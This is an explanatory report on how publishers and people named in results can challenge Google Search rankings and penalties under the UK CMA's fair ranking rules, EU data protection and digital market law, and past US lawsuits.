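Google's spam policy on "site reputation abuse" covers pages that one company places on another's website so that they rank higher than they would on their own. For example, a coupon company might run a discount-code section on a newspaper's site. Google tightened the policy in November 2024. One publisher told the CMA that it was losing more than £1 million a year, and a coupon company reported losing more than 80% of its UK turnover.

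Google replied that sites should not be able to pay for a higher rank, and that thousands of users and site owners had complained about the practice. Google has a point, since the policy did not affect stand-alone coupon sites, which had been competing with rivals that benefited from a newspaper's reputation. The European Commission opened an inquiry into the policy in November 2025.

The CMA also heard from a publisher whose site had manual actions against two sections under this policy. The publisher sent six reconsideration requests. Google rejected them all and gave feedback on only one. After a seventh request, in February 2025, Google lifted the penalty on one of the two sections.

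Google believes this shows that the process worked, and that publishers often need several requests because they don't supply enough information at first. That may be true, but a publisher who gets one piece of feedback in six attempts has little way of finding out what is missing.

### A retailer and the SafeSearch filter

Lovehoney, which sells sexual wellness products, complained about a filter rather than a penalty on one site, so its case is closer to that of the comparison site. Lovehoney and other specialist retailers told the CMA that Google's SafeSearch filter restricts their pages but not those of general retailers, such as Amazon and Boots, that sell the same or similar products. Lovehoney and nine other companies reported that their traffic and sales had fallen substantially since October 2021, by up to 20%. Lovehoney estimated that it had spent more than £140,000 on the problem,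 including its unsuccessful attempts to persuade Google to change the policy.

Google answered that SafeSearch doesn't remove any website from Google. It filters out explicit content for users under 18, and blurs or filters it for adults who have that option switched on. Google says this fits the government's aim of protecting children online. It added that Lovehoney's experience did not reveal a systemic failure in how it handles complaints.

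This is a reasonable defence of having a filter, but the retailers were complaining that the filter treats the same product differently depending on who sells it. An auditor could test that by searching for one product with SafeSearch on and off and noting which shops disappear. The 20% figure is harder to interpret because it comes from the retailers themselves, has no comparison group, and covers a period that starts before Google made blurring the default in 2023.

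The CMA did not decide whether the filter discriminates, but it concluded that Google had not communicated meaningfully with the retailers or changed how it applies the policy to reduce the effect on legitimate businesses. If the retailers are right, the harm is infrastructural. Restoring one product page would not help the other shops, and none of them has an effective way to contest the filter.

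### The UK's fair ranking requirement

On 17 June 2026 the CMA imposed a second set of rules on Google, the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement, two weeks after the publisher conduct requirement. Google must comply from 17 December 2026, and the rules run until 10 October 2030 unless the CMA changes or ends them sooner. They cover unpaid results shown to people in the UK, including results inside AI Overviews and AI Mode, but not advertisements.

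Google must rank these results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria. It may not consider whether a publisher advertises with Google, has another commercial deal with it, has kept its content out of Google's AI, or has exercised legal rights against it. It must judge its own services by the same criteria as equivalent services from other companies.

Some businesses wanted the CMA to define "objective" by standards that outsiders could verify. In its decision explaining the final text, *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), the regulator replied that the word's ordinary meaning was clear enough.

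For the comparison site, the rules cover where Google places its own block of local results on the page, but not how Google designs the block. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* use Google's flight-search box as an example. Google may fill the box entirely with its own content, but it must decide the box's position fairly. The CMA may address the design of such features, and rivals' access to them, in later measures.

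The CMA said it had seen no direct evidence that Google had been ranking unfairly, but it had not tested Google's algorithms, according to its *Search SMS* (2026), a summary of a February meeting with businesses. Google therefore went too far when it argued that the lack of evidence after a 12-month investigation confirmed that its ranking was fair.

The CMA also had not checked a specific example from a few publishers, who suspected that Google had boosted Reddit after a data deal in February 2024. Google pointed out that it had announced an update favouring user-generated content in November 2023. But the CMA also cited an analysis in which Reddit rose from 78th to third among the most visible sites in the US after a further update in August 2024, so the dates don't establish why it rose.

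### Notice of ranking changes

Google must publish information in advance about any "material change", and the notice period depends on whether publishers can do anything about it.

| Type of change | Minimum notice | Examples from the CMA |
|---|---|---|
| Actionable: publishers can act to avoid or reduce the effect | 30 business days | The site reputation abuse policy; a policy against sites that hijack the browser's back button; a change to SafeSearch's default |
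| Significant and explainable: rankings may shift significantly, and Google can explain the change | 15 business days | BERT, a language model that Google adopted in 2019 to interpret queries; a February 2026 update to the Discover feed |

Google must describe the purpose of a change in enough detail for publishers to understand its likely effect, but it need not disclose the signals behind its scores, or anything that would help people manipulate the results. Google illustrates the risk with PageRank, a signal based on the number and quality of links pointing to a site. Because site owners know about PageRank, some buy links to look popular. Google uses other signals to catch these site owners, and those signals would stop working if Google published them. As under the publisher conduct requirement, Google may also withhold sensitive commercial information if it tells the CMA.

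Google made seven core updates, its broad ranking changes, in 2024 and four in 2025. Businesses at the February meeting named these updates as a key concern, and CMA staff told the businesses to expect 30 business days' notice. Under the final text, a core update will usually get 15, because publishers can't take a specific step in response. The definition covers only changes that Google "can explain", so an update it can't explain at all needs no notice.

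The CMA has some protection against Google using this as a loophole. Its *Notice under section 84(3) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* (2026) requires Google to describe the changes it decided were not material and give its reasons. The CMA can challenge these classifications, but only after the changes have happened.

### Who can complain, and about what

The fair ranking requirement sets up separate processes for ranking changes, manual actions and removal from the index.

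A publisher can give feedback on a material change that harms, or may harm, the way a UK market works, if the harm is something other than the purpose Google gave for the change. The CMA excludes feedback that objects to that purpose or is solely about one publisher's rank relative to another's. The owner of the comparison site therefore can't use this process just to complain that the site fell from third place to eighth. The owner could argue, using traffic figures from several sites, that an update meant to reduce spam had demoted every independent site that compares repair shops. Google must collect such feedback, but it doesn't have to send each publisher a reasoned reply.

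For manual actions, Google must give a substantive response to every reconsideration request. The CMA expects this within 14 business days, except in unusually complex cases, and Google must report what percentage took longer. This should prevent another case of six rejections with only one piece of feedback. Publishers may still be unable to argue that Google misread its own policy, which was the other weakness the CMA identified, because the CMA asks Google to maintain its existing reconsideration processes and doesn't say they must allow that argument.

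If Google's staff have removed a site from the index, the publisher can also use a dispute settlement process outside the courts. The CMA will accept an extension of Google's existing EU process to the UK. Several publishers wanted the process to cover demotions too, but the CMA limited it to exclusions. A site that a manual action pushes down to 400th place loses almost as much exposure as one that is removed, but its owner can't use the process.

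None of this helps the mechanic, who publishes nothing on the web and so isn't a "publisher". The newspaper is a publisher, but it is complaining that the correction ranks below the accusation, and the feedback process doesn't cover complaints about how one page ranks relative to another.

### The 50-publisher threshold, with dates

If at least 50 different publishers give feedback on a material change within 30 business days after it takes effect, Google must send the details to the CMA within 15 business days. Several messages from one publisher count as one. But the CMA counts separate brands and sites as separate publishers even when one company owns them, so a media group with 50 titles could reach the threshold alone.

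Suppose Google decides to demote sites that cover their pages with pop-ups and begins the UK rollout on Monday 1 March 2027. The change is actionable because a site can remove its pop-ups. Many independent repair shops use the same booking tool, which opens in a pop-up, while the big chains have their own systems. The shops believe the update is driving customers to the chains, although that was not its purpose.

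The rollout takes two weeks. The rules don't define "business day", so the dates below count Monday to Friday and leave out bank holidays in England and Wales.

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 18 January | Last day for Google to give notice |
| Monday 1 March | Rollout begins, so the change is "introduced" |
| Monday 15 March | Rollout ends, so the change is "effective" |
| Wednesday 28 April | Last day on which feedback counts towards the 50 |
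| Thursday 20 May | Google's deadline for reporting to the CMA, if the 50th publisher gives feedback on 28 April |

Good Friday (26 March) and Easter Monday (29 March) move the end of the feedback period from 26 to 28 April. The bank holiday on 3 May moves Google's deadline from 19 to 20 May. The 31 May bank holiday would matter only if the rollout took a couple of weeks longer. If the change had been significant and explainable instead of actionable, Google could have waited until 8 February to give notice.

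The rules don't specify whether the 15 days start from the 50th piece of feedback or from the end of the feedback period. If they start from the 50th piece and it arrives on 12 April, Google must report by 4 May. A shop that objects when Google gives notice in January should write again after 15 March, because feedback sent before the change takes effect may not count.

If only 49 shops respond, Google doesn't have to send their feedback to the CMA in May. It must still include the number of publishers and a summary in its next compliance report, due on 17 July.

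Reaching 50 doesn't reverse the change. If the CMA thinks the change may be harming a market, it will discuss with Google whether that is happening and how Google could reduce the harm. The rules set no deadline for these talks. The CMA has also said it won't use them to question the aim of a policy, so the shops could hope for an exception for booking tools but not for an end to the rule on pop-ups.

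A fixed threshold suits large markets better than small ones. Only ten companies signed Lovehoney's submission. If the UK has a dozen sites that compare repair shops, an update could ruin all of them and still fall far short of the threshold. The CMA can examine a change on its own initiative, including policies that predate the requirement, so small groups have reason to write to the regulator as well as to Google.

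### What changed between the draft and the final text

The January draft would have put more of the work on Google.

| | Draft, January 2026 | Final text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints covered | Ranking policies and procedures in general | Effects of material changes; manual actions |
| Reports on complaints | Summaries at least every quarter | Within 15 business days if 50 publishers respond; otherwise in regular compliance reports |
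| Study of market effects | Google, in a published report, if the CMA saw signs of serious harm | CMA, in talks with Google |
| Notice | 30 business days for any material change | 30 or 15 business days |
| First check on compliance | Audit, preferably by an independent party | Written plan from Google |
| Replies on manual actions | No time limit | Normally within 14 business days |

Google objected most strongly to doing its own study of the market effects. It said that a report on them would give only Google's view, and that such analysis was the regulator's job. It also said that some policies, such as demoting spam, may be meant to have a large effect on a market.

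The CMA agreed that it was better placed to do the analysis. That is sensible, since few publishers would have trusted Google's verdict on its own policies. But the draft would have required Google to publish its findings and say what it proposed to do, while the final text provides for a discussion between Google and the regulator. Affected publishers lose the chance to challenge a weak report, because they don't see that discussion.

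Google also persuaded the CMA to use the number of complaints to decide when to step in. Google argued that measuring the damage to each complainant would be subjective and favour the loudest. EasyJet, Trainline and others wanted the CMA to look mainly at commercial harm, such as lost clicks and revenue. The CMA accepted Google's figure of 50 complaints but not its condition that all 50 raise similar issues.

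### The six-month exemption

When Google launches a new search feature, it doesn't have to treat its own services and rivals' alike for up to six months, but only for as long as it strictly needs to find out how useful the feature is and where it belongs on the page. The other duties still apply, so Google can't use a launch to punish a publisher for opting out of its AI.

Google asked for the exemption to cover improvements to existing features, and to be able to extend the six months by notifying the CMA. Under the final text, it needs the CMA's approval for either. The rules don't apply to testing before a formal launch, as long as it involves only a small part of UK search traffic.

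The Professional Publishers Association, a trade body, thought the exemption still gave Google too much room while AI was changing search so quickly, according to Press Gazette's *CMA says Google rankings must be fairer and more transparent* (2026). The concern is reasonable, because a comparison site could lose much of its trade in six months, and customers who get used to Google's new feature may not come back when the exemption ends. But Google can't know how useful a new feature is until people have used it.

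The association also criticised the CMA for judging Google by its processes instead of by what happens to rankings. This is a deeper problem, because a company can apply neutral criteria and still harm one kind of publisher, as in the repair shop pop-up example. But judging by results alone would also be hard. Every ranking puts some publishers below others, so the CMA would have to decide how much exposure each kind of site deserves.

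### Would the benefits justify the cost?

Google argued that the CMA's intervention was disproportionate because it was meant to address a lack of trust among a handful of publishers. It offered instead to commit publicly to fair ranking, and to meet with publishers and issue a report every year. The CMA rejected this offer because Google could later rewrite the policies it was promising to follow, and a harmful change might go undiscussed for months before the next meeting.

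The CMA estimated the cost to Google at up to £15 million over five years. Google called this a serious understatement and cited the cost of a single case in France, where it had to pay an outside trustee whose work included handling publishers' complaints.

One specialised search company told the CMA that a complex ranking update could take 500 to 1,000 hours of staff time or more. A publisher said it spent about £100,000 a year on tools to work out how Google ranks pages. Google replied that the CMA had not shown how more notice would have saved them this money. This is Google's best argument about costs, because a publisher with three weeks' warning of a core update still doesn't know what to fix. The case for notice is stronger for actionable changes, where a site can use six weeks to make a specific fix before it loses traffic.

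### Steps towards compliance

Google had a month from 17 June to name a compliance officer and give the CMA a written plan. It had already offered to publish a version of its Fair Wholepage Composition Policy, the internal rules for arranging a results page, and to explain how it presents results fairly in AI Overviews and AI Mode. Before the rules existed, it also gave publishers two months' warning of its policy on back-button hijacking, which is more than the new minimum.

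In the six months before the rules take effect, the CMA planned to discuss specific policies that had drawn complaints. Google had proposed talks about site reputation abuse, SafeSearch and the Discover update, which would include assessing any unintended effects on UK markets. These talks are Lovehoney's best chance of a change under the new regime, because the SafeSearch policy predates the notice and feedback rules.

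There is still little public evidence of what Google has changed. Its first compliance report to the CMA is due on 17 January 2027, a month after the rules take effect, and the CMA expects to make Google publish a summary or a non-confidential version.

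## Using rights under European Union law

The UK's new rules protect publishers and did not help the mechanic. European Union law, by contrast, gives stronger rights to a person named in search results than to a business whose site drops in the ranking. The person can demand a decision from Google, with reasons, and appeal against it. The business mostly has rights to information, and for anything more it depends on the European Commission, the EU's executive, to act against Google.

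| Who can use it | Law | What it offers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person named in results | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Removal of a page from searches for their name | The page stays online and in other searches |
| A business with a website | Regulation 2019/1150 | A description of the main ranking parameters | No complaints system for search engines |
| Regulators, on the public's behalf | Digital Services Act | Risk assessments and audits of the largest search engines | No appeal for sites in the index |
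| A business that relies on Google Search | Digital Markets Act | Fair ranking beside Google's own services; fair access; mediation | The Commission chooses its cases, and Google can decline to mediate |

### A person named in the results

In 2010 Mario Costeja González complained to Spain's data protection authority that Google's results for his name included links to 1998 newspaper notices about an auction of property to recover his social security debts, a matter settled years before. The authority took no action against the newspaper but told Google to remove the links, and Google challenged the order in court. In its *Google Spain* ruling of May 2014, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a search company is responsible for the personal data it processes when it lists results for someone's name. The person can therefore ask it to remove links to information that is inaccurate,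 irrelevant or out of date. The company may refuse if the public has a stronger interest in finding the page, for instance because the person holds public office.

The right now rests on Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and the UK kept its own version after Brexit. The mechanic would use it like this:

1. Fill in Google's online form, giving the name that people search for, the address of each page and the reason for removing it.
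2. Wait for an answer. Google has one month, or three if the request is complex, and must give reasons if it refuses.
3. Complain to the national data protection authority, which costs nothing, or sue Google directly.
4. If the authority rejects the complaint, or says nothing for three months, take the authority to court.

It helps that the accusation is false, but somebody has to prove it. The Court of Justice ruled on who must do so in December 2022, after two managers of an investment group asked Google to delist articles that they said contained false claims. Google had refused because it couldn't tell whether the claims were true. The Court ruled that the person asking for delisting must supply whatever evidence they can reasonably find, but doesn't have to win a case against the website first. If the evidence shows that a significant part of the page is plainly false, Google must delist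 it. Google doesn't have to investigate, and may refuse if the falsehood isn't obvious. If the person then starts legal proceedings over the page's accuracy and tells Google about them, Google must add a warning to the result. UK courts may take this ruling into account but don't have to follow it.

The newspaper's investigation is good evidence for the mechanic. The request goes to Google, so it doesn't matter that nobody can find the page's author.

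However, Google hides the page only from searches that include the mechanic's name, so somebody who types "stolen bicycles" and the name of the town may still find it. The mechanic needs to make a separate request for each copy on another site, since each has its own address, and to each search engine. The Court of Justice also ruled in 2019 that EU law requires delisting only for searches made in the EU. The mechanic can have any one page delisted this way, but the harm remains infrastructural if new copies keep appearing.

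Google says it has received more than 1.5 million delisting requests since 2014, covering more than five million web addresses, and has delisted about half of the addresses. These figures don't show how many refusals were wrong, because few people challenge a refusal.

These rulings all concern lists of links. Courts are still working out who is responsible for a false statement in an AI summary. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* that a Frankfurt court dismissed a surgeon's lawsuit over an AI Overview but confirmed that Google can be liable for false information.

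### The right to an explanation

Regulation 2019/1150, usually called the platform-to-business regulation, has applied since July 2020. Article 5 requires every search engine provider to publish, in plain language, the main parameters that determine its ranking and how much each one matters. If anyone can pay to influence the ranking, the provider must explain how. It doesn't have to reveal its algorithms, or anything that would help people deceive consumers by manipulating results.

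This is less useful to the owner of the comparison site than it sounds. The owner probably already knew that links and page quality matter, and a general description can't explain why one site dropped from third to eighth.

If a search engine removes a business's site or changes its rank because of a third party's complaint, Article 5 lets the business inspect the complaint. For example, a bicycle workshop in the EU that disappeared from search results after a rival reported it could read the rival's allegations and answer them. Trade associations can also go to court to stop a search company from breaking these rules, which spares a small business the cost of suing.

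In November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing the regulation as part of the "Digital Omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU digital law, arguing that newer laws cover much of the same ground. That is roughly true for Google, which must already use transparent ranking conditions under the Digital Markets Act, but not for Bing, which the Commission decided in 2024 not to bring under that Act for search. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to the repeal. The proposal would keep some provisions in force until the end of 2032 because other laws refer to them. One of these is the definition of a search engine, which the Commission relied on in its case against Google in July 2026. Anyone who plans to use Article 5 should first check that it is still in force.

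### Complaint systems that skip search engines

Both Regulation 2019/1150 and the Digital Services Act contain complaint systems, and neither system covers search engines.

Article 11 of the regulation requires "online intermediation services", such as marketplaces and app stores, to run an internal complaints process, and Article 12 requires them to name outside mediators. These services have contracts with the businesses that sell through them, and the complaints process is a way of enforcing those contracts. Google lists the workshop's website without a contract, and the regulation gives website owners only the explanation in Article 5.

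The Digital Services Act has the same gap for a different reason. Under Articles 20 and 21, users can challenge a decision to remove or demote their content, first with the company and then before an independent dispute body. These articles apply to "online platforms", which store content at a user's request and show it to the public. The Act defines search engines separately. So the workshop's owner could appeal if a social network demoted a post about bicycle repairs, but not if Google moved the workshop's website from third place to fortieth.

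The Act's requirements for the largest search engines, Google Search and Bing, are mostly general. Each year the companies must assess whether their systems create serious risks, for example to elections or media diversity, and then reduce those risks. They must also pay for an independent audit and give researchers access to data. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. A publisher may find useful admissions in the published reports, but can't make the company reconsider anything.

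Users can also complain to a national regulator about a breach of the Act. It is unclear whether a site owner counts as a user of the search engine that lists the site. When the legislators explained how to count a search engine's active users, they left out the owners of indexed websites because such owners "do not actively engage with the service".

The best defence of the gap is scale, because Google ranks billions of pages that nobody asked it to store, while a social network decides about its own users' posts. But this doesn't justify the gap for manual actions, which Google's staff already decide one site at a time.

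### Mediation with Google

The Digital Markets Act fills a small part of this gap. It applies only to gatekeepers, the large platform companies that the Commission designates. The Commission designated Google Search in September 2023, and Google had to comply from 7 March 2024.

Two provisions of the Digital Markets Act matter most to websites. Article 6(5) bans a gatekeeper from ranking or displaying its own services more favourably than rivals' similar ones, known as self-preferencing, and requires its ranking conditions to be transparent, fair and non-discriminatory. Article 6(12) requires a gatekeeper to give businesses access to its search engine on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and to publish those terms together with a way to settle disputes.

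Google uses a mediation scheme run by CEDR, a British dispute resolution organisation, to settle disputes. According to CEDR's *The Google Search Mediation Scheme*, a business with a website in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) must first go through Google's internal appeals process. If that fails, the business asks Google to agree to mediation. If Google agrees, it supplies a code, which the business needs for its application to go ahead. The business then summarises its case in up to 500 words, and the mediation usually takes place online within 60 business days. The mediator has up to seven hours for the case, including preparation. Google pays the mediator's fees under CEDR's *GSMS Mediation Agreement* (2025).

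The mediator helps the two sides negotiate and doesn't decide who is right. CEDR says that 85% of mediations end in a settlement, but this appears to be its overall rate, and it gives no separate figure for disputes with Google.

The scheme's main limit, going by CEDR's description, is that it excludes disputes about ranking, prominence or position. It only resolves disputes about whether a site meets the conditions for entering Google's index. It therefore suits a site that Google has shut out completely, but is no use to the comparison site or the workshop, which are both in the index. If Google ranks them unfairly, they can report it to the Commission, which doesn't have to follow up, or sue in a national court.

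### The decision of 23 July 2026

The Commission used Article 6(5) against Google's search results for the first time in July 2026. Its finding, published as the European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026), is that Google's parent company, Alphabet, ranks its own services more favourably than similar services from others. The decision runs to 153 pages and covers nine services, which Rijo lists:

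- shopping results, both paid and free
- flights
- trains
- hotels and other lodging
- local places, such as restaurants
- Google Maps
- translation
- sports results
- games, such as the solitaire that people can play on the results page

The local places unit matters most to a site comparing repair shops because it competes directly with that site at the top of the page.

#### The test and the evidence

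For each service, the Commission asked whether it was distinct from Google Search and appeared on the results page, whether other companies offered similar services that Google also ranked, and whether Google treated its own more favourably.

The answer to the first question settled most of the case. The law defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. The Commission found that a box on the results page becomes a separate service when people can do more with it than search. For shopping or travel, they must be able to filter and compare competing offers in order to buy. For other queries, they must be able to do something unrelated to searching, such as playing a game.

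A box can also fail because of where its content comes from. Google fills its sports results mainly with data licensed from particular suppliers rather than found by searching the web, and it writes the solitaire game itself.

For the second question, the Commission compared what services do rather than asking whether users see them as substitutes, the usual test in competition cases. Sports sites such as Kicker.de and lequipe.fr do much the same job as Google's sports box, but Google lists them as ordinary links.

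The evidence on the third question came largely from the search results page. The lodging box has a calendar, a guest selector, filters and a map that people can drag and zoom, above a list of up to four offers. Google's shopping box opens a preview with prices, ratings, shipping costs and return policies. Shopping also has its own tab at the top of the page, which no rival comparison service has. Google removed some links to Maps in 2024, but the address and directions buttons on local results still opened Google Maps. Rival map and booking services had no such buttons.

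Anyone can check this kind of evidence with a screenshot, and Google can't attribute it to a seasonal fall in demand, as it might with a drop in traffic. It doesn't show that any rival lost customers, but the Commission didn't have to show that, because Article 6(5) bans the conduct whatever its effects.

#### Alphabet's defence

Alphabet mostly disputed the definition of a search engine. It argued that the law allows search results in any format, including direct answers, and that "all websites" describes what a company must be able to search to count as a search engine, without limiting what it may show. No engine returns results from every website for a query, and crawling is a poor way to collect fresh prices or live scores, so engines also rely on licensed data and feeds. Alphabet also said that a box is a separate service only if people use it for a different purpose, and that the Commission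 should have proved this with evidence about users.

The Commission agreed that results can take any format but rejected the rest. It judged a box's purpose by its functions, without asking users what they thought they were doing.

Alphabet has a reasonable point. Somebody who types "bicycle repair shops" and taps a filter for "open now" probably thinks they are still searching. A test based on functions can turn an ordinary improvement to a search engine into a separate business that the company must share space with. But people have seen Google's boxes for so long that they would naturally call them part of search in a user survey. The result of the Commission's test at least doesn't depend on how used to the boxes people are.

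Alphabet also complained about its access to the case file. The Commission replied that the company's advisers had received non-confidential copies of every document behind the preliminary findings and had spent two weeks with the file in Brussels in spring 2025.

#### The fine and the orders

The Commission fined Alphabet €460 million over Google's search engine. A separate decision on the same day added €430 million over Google's app store, so the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) gives the combined total. The Act allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, which would have been about €35.6 billion. The search fine was 0.13% of turnover, or roughly eleven hours of Alphabet's sales.

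The Commission called the breach serious and at least negligent, and dated it from 7 March 2024, about 28 months earlier. It reduced the fine because this was one of the first decisions under the Act. It also rejected Alphabet's argument that the Commission normally imposes no fine when a case raises new legal questions.

The Commission's orders matter more than the money. Alphabet had 60 days to end the breach and explain how it would do so, a deadline of 21 September 2026 if counted from the day of the decision. It could choose to give similar rivals the same prominence as its own services or to remove that prominence from its own. If it does neither, the Commission can adopt a further decision imposing penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay, or about €49 million a day on 2025 figures.

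#### What Google changed

Google rolled out a new layout in Europe on 8 September. According to Reuters, one specialised search engine now appears at the top, followed by two others with less detail. A carousel of hotels, airlines or restaurants sits below them, without features such as real-time prices.

Google called this the biggest drop in quality in its search engine's history, and a senior vice-president, Nick Fox, said it helped online intermediaries "at the expense of local businesses". Stanciuc (2026), in *Google made EU search worse, and announced it*, points out that every figure behind the warning comes from Google, so nobody outside the company can check it. Google also has an obvious interest in making the order look harmful.

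Still, Fox describes a real conflict. If Google applies this layout to "bicycle repair shops", the comparison site may gain and the workshop may lose, because searchers would pass through the comparison site before reaching the workshop. The workshop would do better under the old layout if its own listing appeared in Google's local box.

The new layout also leaves Google's algorithm to determine which rival gets the top place and which two come next. A fourth comparison site gets none of the extra prominence, and its owner still has no way to appeal. The order limits how far Google can favour itself, but it doesn't reduce anyone's dependence on Google's ranking. CER's *Commission decision against Alphabet under Article 6(5) DMA* (2026), issued by trade bodies on the day of the decision, warned that the central question was how compliance would work in practice.

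#### The appeal

Google said in July that it intended to appeal, PYMNTS reported. It had two months and ten days from receiving the decision, until early October, to do so. An appeal doesn't suspend the orders or the fine, although Alphabet can provide a guarantee while the case continues.

The News International's *Google challenges EU orders to open android and search data to rivals* (2026) and Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) cover a separate case, Google's appeal over two orders of 16 July, one on sharing search data under Article 6(11) and the other on opening Android to rival AI assistants.

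#### AI Overviews

The finding doesn't mention AI Overviews or AI Mode. The Commission said only that Google had made proposals for applying the decision's principles to them and that talks would continue, but gave no date. The UK's fair ranking requirement expressly covers results inside both.

The Commission's test doesn't settle how a case about AI Overviews would be decided. An overview that compares repair shops and lets people filter them by price would look much like the lodging box, but a three-sentence answer to a question about punctures offers nothing to filter or buy. Google could say that the text comes from searching the open web, which is what a search engine does. A publisher could reply that Google wrote the answer itself, just as it made the solitaire game. The Frankfurt court took a narrow view of what counts as a separate product under Article 6(5), but accepted that the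 question remains open.

### The inquiry into site reputation abuse

On 13 November 2025 the Commission opened a second case about Google Search, over the policy against site reputation abuse that had led to the seven reconsideration requests in the UK. According to SCL's *European Commission launches investigation into potential Digital Markets Act breach by Google*, the Commission's monitoring had indicated that Google was demoting news sites that carried content from commercial partners. The inquiry relies on Article 6(12) as well as Article 6(5), as Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the EU's Investigation Into Google's Search Policy* explains.

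Google offered changes in May 2026 to settle the case, and announced them on 28 August in its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026). Since 30 August, manual actions under this policy have not affected results shown to people in the EEA. Google may instead treat the affected section as separate from the rest of the site, so that over time it gets its own ranking.

Google can push down a newspaper's discount-code section through a manual action, or it can separate the section from the rest of the site, so that it no longer benefits from the newspaper's reputation and has to compete with other coupon sites. Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, notes that the section may end up ranking about the same either way. The reasons for the fall differ, and separation is easier to defend because the section ranks where a stand-alone coupon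 site of equal quality would. Separation is also harder to notice because it happens gradually and Google gives no timetable.

A page can now rank differently in the UK than in the European Economic Area, which the UK is not part of. A discount page, for example, could appear on the first screen in Dublin and be hard to find in London. A publisher that tracks its position from one country will miss this difference, and should compare clicks by country in Search Console before blaming an update.

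The change also brings better recourse. Google promises EEA sites a new reconsideration process with quick answers and fuller reasons, according to its help page as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Won't Enforce Its Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions In Europe* (2026). Eligible sites can then go to mediation, which was previously only for sites outside the index. Google gave no deadline for its "quick" answers, whereas the UK rules give 14 business days.

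According to the headline of Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026), Google changed the policy to avoid a fine. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, reports in *Google пішла на поступки ЄС через політику боротьби зі спамом* (2026) that the Commission welcomed the change and will monitor it. Google made the change before the Commission reached any finding, so there is no ruling on whether the old policy was illegal. A publisher that wants compensation for traffic it lost in 2025 will have to prove the breach itself.

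### The inquiry into publishers' content

On 9 December 2025 the Commission opened an investigation into how Google uses other people's content for AI. The investigation falls under ordinary competition law, which bans the abuse of a dominant position. The Commission is examining whether Google uses publishers' pages in AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them appropriately, and whether publishers can refuse without losing their place in Google Search. It is also examining Google's use of YouTube videos to train AI models.

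Rijo's timeline of the EU cases, which runs to September 2026, lists the opening of this investigation but no decision. Competition investigations have no legal deadline. Google's new AI setting in Search Console has weakened the complaint about refusal but does not address payment.

### How long redress takes

Google Shopping is the only European search case that has fully concluded, and part of the July 2026 decision concerns the same conduct.

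| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2008 | Google begins favouring its own shopping service in Germany and the UK, by the Commission's finding |
| November 2009 | Foundem, a small British price comparison site, complains to the Commission |
| November 2010 | The Commission opens its investigation |
| June 2017 | The Commission fines Google €2.42 billion |
| November 2021 | The EU's General Court upholds the fine |
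| September 2024 | The Court of Justice rejects Google's final appeal |
| November 2025 | A Berlin court awards damages to Idealo, a German price comparison site |

The Commission needed much more evidence than it did in 2026, because competition law required it to show that the conduct could harm competition. It analysed about 1.7 billion search queries and found that Google had placed its own service at or near the top, while even the best-placed rival appeared on average on page four. After certain demotions, traffic to some rival sites fell suddenly by 85% in the UK and by up to 92% in Germany.

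The fine went to the EU budget, not to Google's rivals. Idealo sued in Berlin in 2019 and later put its claim at €3.3 billion. The court awarded it about €465 million including interest, roughly a seventh of that. The award came almost 18 years after the conduct began in Germany, and few small companies could have waited that long. Google said it would appeal. In July 2026 a Stockholm court also awarded damages to Klarna Technologies for harm to its comparison shopping business.

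The Digital Markets Act is supposed to be faster, and so far it has been. The Commission took 28 months from opening its case to fining Google for self-preferencing, compared with more than six and a half years in Google Shopping, but it still missed the Act's 12-month target.

The July decision should also help other companies that sue. National courts in the EU may not contradict it, so a comparison site no longer has to prove that Google favoured its own local places unit. *Google rivals in Europe line up for damages after record EU fine* (Euronews, 2026) reports that rivals were preparing claims within days. UK courts don't have to follow the findings, and PYMNTS reports that Google has already argued in a UK case that they belong to a separate legal framework.

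Claimants must still prove how much they lost, which the Commission did not assess. The owner of the comparison site would need the calculation with matched sites, using traffic from before and after March 2024. Search Console keeps only 16 months of data, so the figures from before the breach are available only if the owner exported them or has records from another source.

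## Bringing a ranking dispute before a United States court

The owner of the comparison site would have a weaker legal position in the United States than in the UK or the EU. No general federal law makes a search company announce ranking changes, give reasons for a demotion or hear an appeal. The constitutional right to due process doesn't apply to Google because it is a private company. Most sites have no contract with Google about their ranking, so they can't sue for breach. To get a judge to review a demotion, the owner has to find some other law that Google broke. Google can then argue that the First Amendment protects its rankings as speech.

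### Four lawsuits over rankings

Search King, an Oklahoma company, sold advertising on other people's websites and based its prices on PageRank, the score Google published for each site at the time. In 2002 Google cut Search King's score. The company sued for tortious interference, or wrongful damage to its business contracts. Its score recovered in November 2002, but according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the company continued the lawsuit "as a matter of principle".

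A federal court refused Search King an injunction against Google in January 2003 and dismissed the case that May. Internet Library's *Search King, Inc. v. Google Technology, Inc* reports that the January order found the demotion had hurt Search King's traffic, but held that a ranking is a protected opinion and so can't be the wrongful act that an interference claim needs.

KinderStart, a directory and search engine for parents of young children, said it lost 70% of its traffic after Google demoted it in 2005. The *Order (1) Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss with Leave to Amend* (2006) records that in its first complaint, KinderStart called Google a common carrier, a business that must serve everyone, like a telephone company. Judge Jeremy Fogel dismissed that complaint but let KinderStart amend it, then dismissed the amended version for good in March 2007.

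This time the claims failed for ordinary legal reasons. Google isn't the government, so it couldn't violate KinderStart's free speech rights. The antitrust claim failed because nobody paid for searches in KinderStart's proposed "search market", and Fogel held that a market needs sales. That reasoning now looks weaker, since the government won its monopoly case in 2024 over a search service that is free to users. *KinderStart v. Google Dismissed* (Goldman, 2007) reports that Fogel also ordered KinderStart's lawyer to pay some of Google's legal fees.

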